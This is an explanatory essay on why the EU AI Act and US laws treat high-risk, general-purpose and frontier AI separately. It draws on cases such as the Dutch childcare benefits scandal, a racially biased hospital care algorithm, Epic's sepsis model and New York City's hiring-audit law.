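# Why high-risk, general-purpose and frontier AI are given their own rules

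## What are high-risk systems, general-purpose models and frontier models?

Lawmakers writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) use the categories of high-risk systems, general-purpose models and frontier models. A high-risk system is one that organisations use in a sensitive domain, such as hiring, credit, medicine or policing, where errors can seriously harm people. A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. It may have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could severely harm public safety, such as the ability to give substantial help with biological weapons or a large-scale cyberattack.

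The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for all three kinds, though it uses a different term for frontier models. Several US states have passed or debated laws on at least one kind. The same piece of software can involve all three, because "high-risk" describes what people do with a system, "general-purpose" describes the breadth of a model's abilities, and "frontier" describes how advanced those abilities are.

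### Models, systems and the companies around them

A model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training until the model turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into a useful output. A system is what people use, and it contains a model together with an interface and other software. ChatGPT is a system that runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and works out from its input what to produce, such as a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision. The Act defines general-purpose models, but not models in general or AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. According to the Commission's guidance, the existing definitions cover agents, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose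 model and usually has an interface, which makes it a system.

A provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer or a hospital. Between the two there is often a downstream provider, a company that integrates its own or someone else's model into a system.

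Engineers also build the two kinds of AI differently. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) contrast general-purpose AI with "task-specific" AI, which engineers train on examples of one task with known answers, such as past loan applications and whether each borrower repaid. A general-purpose language model learns by self-supervision, in which it predicts words hidden from it in a text. To do this well across billions or trillions of examples, it has to form an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks nobody trained it on. Another company can later adapt the model to a single task by fine-tuning, a further round of training, without knowing how the original developer built it. Wang and colleagues still count the result as general-purpose AI.

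### The legal definitions

The AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. It bans some practices outright, puts strict requirements on high-risk systems, requires transparency from a third group and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product safety laws in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Second, a system can also be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The overview's examples include exam scoring, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and software that sorts CVs for recruiters.

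A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act allows this exception for a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A provider that relies on one of these exceptions must document its reasoning and register the system. The exceptions do not apply to a system that profiles people, which in EU law means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

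An AI system's legal status depends largely on its intended purpose, the use for which the provider offers it. Two identical programs can therefore have different legal status if their providers offer them for different uses. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents all count as evidence of the intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, lists only two points to settle first, whether the software is an AI system and what its intended purpose is.

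General-purpose models are defined by their ability rather than their provider's purpose. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider releases it, and other companies can integrate it into a variety of systems. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not yet been released to the market.

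The Act does not define a frontier model. Its nearest equivalent is a general-purpose model with systemic risk. "High-impact capabilities" are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. That impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is broader than what most writers on frontier AI mean by dangerous capability, since a model with an enormous number of users could qualify through reach. The standard also rises as the most advanced models improve. Regulators need something easier to measure, and most laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations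 used to train the model.

These are the Act's definitions as of May 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation of 8 July, has since amended the Act to simplify its implementation.

American usage is less settled. US laws generally use "developer" where the EU uses "provider". Colorado's 2024 AI law has a category of "high-risk" systems much like the European one, with requirements for developers across many domains. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used "covered model" for the models it would have regulated and "critical harm" for the damage it was meant to prevent. Some bills define AI in a way that doesn't match the systems their rules suit. Wang and colleagues point to New York's A6453-B, the bill behind the state's RAISE Act, which defines AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, although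 its provisions on the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) clearly concern large generative models. Conversely, New Mexico's HB 60 includes systems that generate content in its definition of AI, yet it requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which suits a credit-scoring formula but hardly fits a chatbot.

### Three examples

One example is an older kind of CV-screening tool, which a software company trains on past applications to rank new ones. It does one job, so it is neither general-purpose nor frontier. It is high-risk under the AI Act because recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the exceptions are unlikely to apply because it evaluates individual applicants from their personal data. The software company is the provider, and the employer who buys the tool is the deployer.

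A general chat model can draft letters, write code, translate and summarise, so it is a general-purpose model whatever anyone does with it. Whether a chat system that runs on it is also high-risk depends on the use, and lawyers disagree about the hard cases. For example, a personnel manager might paste fifty CVs into an ordinary chat assistant and ask for the best five. A commentary in CEE Legal Matters, a legal news service, describes two readings of this case. One is that the provider never intended this use and merely failed to prevent it, so most of the responsibility moves to the deployer. The other is that a provider whose acceptable-use policy mentions such an application has acknowledged it as a function of the system.

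For example, the American company Anthropic describes Claude Mythos, which it introduced in 2026, as a general-purpose frontier model. Anthropic has limited access to vetted partners, saying that wider release could help criminals attack computer systems. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' work, the model's skill at finding security flaws seems to come from its general ability to understand and modify complex software. The commentary compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine, which can be dangerous even before manufacturers decide whether to fit it to civilian or military craft.

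The categories can overlap. If one of Anthropic's partners built a CV-screening product on Mythos and sold it to employers, the product would be a high-risk system and the model inside it would be both general-purpose and frontier. Anthropic would have duties as the provider of the model, the partner as the provider of the system and the employer as its deployer. A law that covered only one category would leave out at least one of these companies or dangers.

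### How rules differ in trigger, timing and force

A use-based rule applies because of what someone uses an AI system for. A model-based rule applies because of a property of the model, such as its training compute or its score on a capability test. A developer-based, or entity-based, rule applies because of a feature of the developer, such as its revenue or research spending. The AI Act's high-risk rules are use-based, and its rules for general-purpose models are model-based.

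Rules also differ in when they apply. Some apply before harm occurs, such as a requirement that a provider test and document a product before selling it. Others apply afterwards, such as fines or the right to sue for compensation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal for the Act combined requirements on design and development before a system reaches the market with official checks after.

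The documents that companies follow differ in legal force. A law binds everyone within its scope. A technical standard is usually optional, but once the EU has officially cited a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Providers of general-purpose models can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. A safety framework is a document a developer publishes about which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Unless the law requires a framework, the developer can change or abandon it at will.

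### How the EU came to need more than one category

The AI Act began as a proposal to regulate only the uses of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 21 April 2021. It confined the regulatory burdens to systems likely to pose high risks to fundamental rights and safety, and placed at most light transparency duties on other systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* briefing describes the draft as focused on "the specific utilisation of AI systems". The draft contained no duties for general-purpose models as such.

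Critics noticed the gap that summer, during the public consultation. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) supported the approach overall but gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, for decisions in law or healthcare. The draft did not make clear whether the model's maker or the company adapting it had to meet the requirements, and they warned that this could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to deal with the question before such systems dominated the market. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, filed the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) in the same consultation. It returned to the subject the following March in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), arguing that a single flaw in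 a general-purpose system can affect many applications built on it.

The draft then went to the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament, the two bodies that amend and adopt EU laws. According to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), the Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI in November 2021, and the French presidency developed the idea in 2022. Industry objected, and in September 2022 BSA, a software trade association, complained that a compromise text from the Czech presidency would impose most of the Act's requirements on general-purpose tools regardless of risk or use.

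The Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December 2022. According to its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems that could become part of high-risk ones, but only after a consultation, an impact assessment and a further legal act specifying how. The Council's text still relied on intended purpose. It defined a general-purpose system, in a passage quoted by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, as one that the provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition or translation. Under another clause, which Muller reproduces in a statement to the German parliament, any mention of intended purpose was to be read as a reference to possible high-risk use. The final Act dropped this workaround and defined general-purpose models by their abilities.

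OpenAI had released ChatGPT about a week before the Council's vote. Uuk disputes the common claim that the chatbot took European lawmakers by surprise. He argues that it made a known problem politically impossible to ignore. Uuk has a stake in the story because he writes for the Future of Life Institute, one of the critics of 2021. But Clarke and colleagues described the same problem in their submission more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so he is right at least about the order of events. The larger change did come after ChatGPT, in June 2023, when the Parliament proposed a dedicated, tiered regime for what it called foundation models, another name for large models with a wide range of uses.

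That proposal nearly ended the negotiations. On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and the Council favoured codes of conduct instead. The two sides compromised on tiered rules, with stricter ones only for "high-impact" models. Negotiators agreed on this within the first 22 hours of the final talks, which opened on 6 December, and the news service Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. According to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the deal of 9 December kept the rules for high-risk uses, added transparency duties for all foundation models and put a stricter regime on those with performance "well above the average". The final law called foundation models general-purpose AI models and gave open-source releases lighter duties, unless the model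 carries systemic risk. After votes in the Parliament and the Council, the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online.

### The three arguments for separate rules

Supporters of dedicated rules give a different reason for each kind of AI. They argue that high-risk systems should meet stricter requirements than other software because mistakes in domains such as hiring, credit, medicine and policing can seriously harm people. They want separate rules for general-purpose models because a fault in the model passes into every product built on it, and often only the company that made the model can know of the fault and fix it. For frontier models, they argue that harm may come before any ordinary use begins, or may be too large for compensation to repair, so the rules have to apply to the model and its developer before any harm occurs.

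## Why should AI in sensitive domains face stricter rules than other software?

Most software reaches the market without any official check. If a photo editor keeps crashing, the user notices, complains and buys another one. Supporters of stricter rules argue that this safeguard fails when an organisation uses AI to judge people. The person harmed by a bad decision is usually not the software's customer, and may never learn that software was involved.

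### The argument

The first argument for stricter rules is that a wrong result can deprive someone of a job, a loan, a benefit or timely treatment, and correcting it later often can't restore what they lost. For example, a family evicted because its benefits stopped does not get its home back when the payments resume.

Software also repeats its errors. A biased recruiter harms the applicants she reviews, whereas a company can sell one ranking model to hundreds of employers, and every copy will make the same mistake. Someone the model ranks too low at one firm will probably be ranked too low at other firms that use it. But once somebody finds the error, one correction can fix every copy.

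The European Commission says the AI Act is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, and so cannot tell whether it treated someone unfairly, for example in hiring or in a benefit application. Even the engineers may not be able to trace how a complex model reached a decision, and vendors keep their models and training data secret for commercial reasons.

People judged by AI in these domains can rarely opt out. A job applicant does not choose the employer's software, and a benefit claimant cannot go to another tax office. The organisation that chooses the software has little reason to notice some kinds of mistake. For example, an employer who gets twenty good candidates from a screening tool will never meet a better candidate the tool rejected.

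People harmed by these systems may also struggle to complain. They would have to discover that an AI system was involved, get evidence from the organisation that holds it, and pay for a case that may cost more than they lost. The Commission says existing legislation gives some protection but not enough, which critics of the Act dispute. If the Commission is right, complaints and lawsuits will come too late and too rarely, so somebody has to test the system before it is used on people.

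Little of this reasoning is specific to AI. In Britain's Post Office scandal, faults in ordinary accounting software led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran local branches. AI is clearly worse only in that its workings are technically harder to understand. The argument therefore supports strict rules for any software that makes or shapes serious decisions about people, and a law limited to AI covers only some of that software.

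### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, who administer the country's childcare benefit, adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authorities suspended the benefits of parents whose applications scored high and investigated them. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, could lead the authorities to demand large sums, payable at once. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and many fell into debt or lost their jobs or homes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

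By the end of 2025 the government had assessed more than 69,000 applications for compensation, according to its letter to the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. Parents it recognised as victims received about €40,400 on average. In answers that the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), published in March, the government put total payments at over €1.7 billion and said that about 60% of recognised victims had received the minimum of €30,000. Dividing the total by the average gives roughly 42,000 parents. Because the payments cover the whole scandal, this figure is not a count of the people the model harmed. A government letter in the official publications, Officiële bekendmakingen (2026), also mentions press reports of possible overcompensation.

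The tax office's risk model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. The model was also self-learning, meaning that it adjusted itself from experience without a programmer specifying the change, and the officials who used it saw a score but not the information behind it. The tax office also kept data on second nationalities. The Dutch data protection authority found that the office still had more than 1.4 million people on record as dual nationals in May 2018, four years after it should have deleted the entries, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator later fined the office €2.75 million, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. The tax office has said that it has not used dual nationality in the risk model since October 2018,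 according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

But people chose those inputs. An internal investigation found that staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The tax office also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Being on it raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefits, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Officials' suspicions could thus become input data for a risk score that looked neutral.

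The tax authorities' own rules caused the worst financial damage. The authorities had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to recover as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were correct. The demand for immediate repayment would have ruined a family whether a model or a lottery had selected it. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. Strict rules for AI might have exposed the discrimination early, because somebody would have had to examine the inputs, but they would not have made the repayment policy less harsh.

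### Two medical algorithms

Researchers had better access to a widely used American algorithm that helps hospitals choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra care, such as more nursing support and appointments. By industry estimates, insurers and health systems apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records and costs.

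At this hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the program. Black patients at that threshold had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

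The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developer trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year as a stand-in for medical need, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were relative to White patients. To explain the cost gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and unequal treatment in the health system.

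It is hard to call this a malfunction. Unequal access to care produced the data, the developer chose what to predict, and the hospitals treated the score as a measure of need. The choice of target made a large difference. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% in the one that predicted flare-ups of chronic illness.

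Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment but corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. A human who sees the score before deciding is evidently a weak safeguard when the score measures the wrong thing.

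The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The repair was fairly simple once the problem was known, which is good evidence that testing matters. The 46.5% figure deserves more caution, since it comes from a simulation at one hospital and measures need by counting chronic conditions.

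Other medical tools have been less accurate than their buyers had reason to expect. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's accuracy is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined independent studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. The model was a form of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, so commercial secrecy rather than complexity kept outsiders from inspecting it.

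The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. At an alarm threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the health systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alarms. Epic says that 731 hospitals use the new version and that more than 100 organisations still use the old one. As Wong and colleagues note, hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Hospitals were responsible for that lack of testing, though Epic was responsible for the old model's weak predictions.

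### How the AI Act applies the argument

The AI Act's two routes into the high-risk class correspond to two kinds of harm. The route for products in Annex I is mainly about physical safety and covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The route for uses in Annex III is mainly about people's rights and opportunities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary for businesses, lists Annex III areas including recruitment and worker management, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so the Dutch model would very probably be high-risk.

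Article 6(3) exempts Annex III tools that pose no significant risk. The exemption can cover software that converts CVs to a standard format, but not software that scores applicants, because scoring them is profiling. According to Legal 500, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement in a decision would not alone keep a system out of the high-risk class. Nor would terms of service that ban high-risk uses, if the marketing promotes those uses. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026.

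Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems, and the provider is responsible for meeting them. The table shows how each article applies to a benefits model like the Dutch one.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for a benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Work out what happens to a parent whom the model wrongly flags |
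| 10 | Use suitable, representative data and examine it for bias | Justify or remove citizenship as an input |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Let an inspector see the inputs and how they affect the score |
| 12 | Record events automatically | Trace when and how the system scored a particular family |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions and information about limits | Tell officials that a high score is not evidence of fraud |
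| 14 | Allow effective human oversight | Let officials understand and overrule a score |
| 15 | Achieve and declare suitable accuracy, and resist faults and attacks | State how often the model flags correct applications |

These duties apply from December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2028 for the products in Annex I, after a postponement in 2026. For most Annex III systems, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the system significantly affects them. This right addresses the lack of explanation that Dutch parents faced.

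Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. Products in Annex I go through the procedure their own safety laws already require, with an outside body involved. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself and can rely on harmonised standards where these exist, though some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and, for Annex III uses, generally has to register the system in an EU database.

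Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker than an outside inspection, but it leaves the company with the most at stake to judge the product. The gap between Epic's accuracy figures and the independent ones is a reason to doubt that self-assessment is enough. Even a company that tests honestly can get results that don't hold elsewhere, as the differences between the four health systems show. Documentation and logs at least give a regulator something to check later.

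Article 27 of the EU AI Act separately requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom this will affect, what harm may follow, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The duty applies to the first use of a system, according to the copy of the article published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A deployer can rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, but it must update outdated information and notify the supervising authority of the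 results.

In November 2026 the Commission released a draft template for these assessments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It comes with a notice on who must do the assessment and when. Feedback is due by 15 January 2027, and deployers could volunteer to try the template. It will be compulsory once the Commission finalises it.

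Practical help of this kind seems necessary. FRA (2025), a report by the Agency for Fundamental Rights based on interviews, concluded that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. In the Dutch case, the tax authorities began using the model without a human rights assessment, which Article 27 would now require. But Article 27 does not apply to most private employers. A supermarket chain that screens job applicants with AI has to follow the provider's instructions and oversee the system, but it doesn't have to write a rights assessment.

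### A hiring tool with unequal results

A test for bias can compare the rates at which a hiring tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and the tool selects 300 from A and 200 from B for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67.

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for judging such results. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often, that is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group with the lower rate. The tool fails because 0.67 is below 0.8. It would have needed to select 240 people from group B to pass.

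The ratio can show that outcomes differ enough to need an explanation, but not why they differ. The tool may have learned from an employer's past prejudice, or it may put weight on something irrelevant that is less common in group B. Or the applicants in group A may have had more of the experience the job requires. To tell these apart, an investigator has to look at what the tool measures and whether those measures predict good work. Under US discrimination law, an employer can similarly defend a selection procedure by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

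The ratio also doesn't account for how many people applied. If each group had ten applicants, selection rates of 30% and 20% would mean three people and two, and selecting one more person from group B would make the rates equal. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times if both groups had the same probability of selection. The result also depends on whether one compares selections or rejections. The tool rejects 70% of group A and 80% of group B, and 70 ÷ 80 is 0.875, which makes the gap look much smaller.

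A good ratio doesn't prove that a tool is fair or useful. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 but be useless to the employer. The American care algorithm predicted costs accurately but did badly on another reasonable test. The AI Act sets no minimum ratio. It requires providers to look for bias in their data but lets them choose the test.

Finding bias also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, but European data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity. According to Legal 500, the 2026 amendments allow providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and allow deployers to do so in exceptional cases. Leaving out the sensitive data would not make a system fair, as the algorithm that never used race showed.

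### Is a list of domains too crude?

Critics object that a domain is a poor measure of danger. A list of domains can impose paperwork on a harmless tool because recruiters use it, and can miss a harmful tool because nobody thought to include its use. Article 6(3) of the Act addresses the first problem by exempting minor tools from the high-risk duties, but providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. The Agency for Fundamental Rights warned in its findings that this filter could become a loophole. Providers must document the decision and register the system, which makes abuse easier to detect if authorities have enough staff to check.

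Annex III leaves out some sensitive uses. Its entry on eligibility for healthcare services covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. A private European hospital that used the American care algorithm could therefore fall outside it, unless the software counted as a medical device. Annex III also doesn't mention tools that landlords use to choose tenants, although some may count as credit scoring. Colorado's 2024 law did include housing. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the areas it already lists.

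A law could instead cover every AI system that seriously affects someone, whatever the domain. It would miss fewer harmful tools, but each company would have to predict its product's effects before it knew which rules applied. A list of domains is easier to follow and enforce, at least in principle, and it places the duties where all five parts of the argument are most likely to apply. The list's errors are a reason to revise it and keep the exemption narrow, but they don't refute the case for testing recruitment software more than a photo editor.

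Estimates of how many systems the list covers vary widely. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. In 2022, the German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in companies, and partner organisations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups, of which 33% expected their own systems to be high-risk. appliedAI then examined 106 systems used in business. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share of that sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

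None of these figures describes the whole market today. The start-ups were giving their own opinions, the 106 systems were not a random sample, and all three estimates were based on drafts that lawmakers later changed. The 40% is still the most awkward figure for defenders of the list, because a list's main advantage is supposed to be that companies can tell whether they are on it.

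## What happened where rules for high-risk AI were tried?

New York City, Colorado and the EU have passed dedicated rules for AI in sensitive domains, but only New York's have been in force long enough to study. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties six days before most of them were due to start. In New York, it was hard to tell which tools the rules covered, and the same problem came up in appliedAI's survey of business systems.

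### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and applies to software that screens job applicants or assesses employees for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias before using it and every year after that. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using impact ratios, the measure behind the four-fifths rule.

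The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure could help someone sue the employer under ordinary discrimination law. Supporters expected applicants to use the published results to avoid biased tools, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer ones.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, tested whether applicants could find this information. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice, including 11 that had published both. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and of these, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. Most of the sample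 came from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it doesn't represent the whole job market. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. For example, a company that gives a ranking tool's score 60% of the weight and the interview 40% needs an audit, but a company that uses the same tool with the weights reversed doesn't. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

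The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have an audit it prefers not to publish. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

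Employers with bad audit results also have a reason not to publish them, because a discrimination case could cost more than the fine, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Such withholding may explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test, even though auditors said that many tools on the market fail it.

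### What the published audits leave out

A later search found more signs of unequal results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, published by 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

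Even a good ratio may be unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. For example, suppose a tool selects 50% of White applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black. The ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9, which passes the four-fifths test. Now suppose another 50 applicants are Black but did not state their race. If the tool rejected all 50, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 63%, and the ratio would be about 1.27.

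Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

The law also lets employers rely on data that reveal little about their own hiring. An auditor can pool results from many employers that use the same tool, even if they set different pass marks. When there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. Some auditors used randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats applicants.

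### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *Null Compliance* had earlier reported no known complaints under the law. The lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law if most callers could not reach the right office, and most applicants would not have known that they had anything to complain about.

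The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems, which the department could have found without any change in the law because the documents were public. Employers that wrongly treat themselves as exempt are harder to find, because someone has to look inside the company. The department has agreed to interview employers and request demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which may help.

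### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was much broader. It covered decisions about education, employment, lending, healthcare, housing and insurance, and it placed duties on both developers and deployers. Developers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy and assess the system's impact every year, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*.

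The act had lost much of its political support before anyone sued. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, as KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports. Five other leading Colorado Democrats later pressed the legislature for a delay, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have enforced the act. Lawmakers failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A working group set up by Polis published a framework for revising the act in March 2026.

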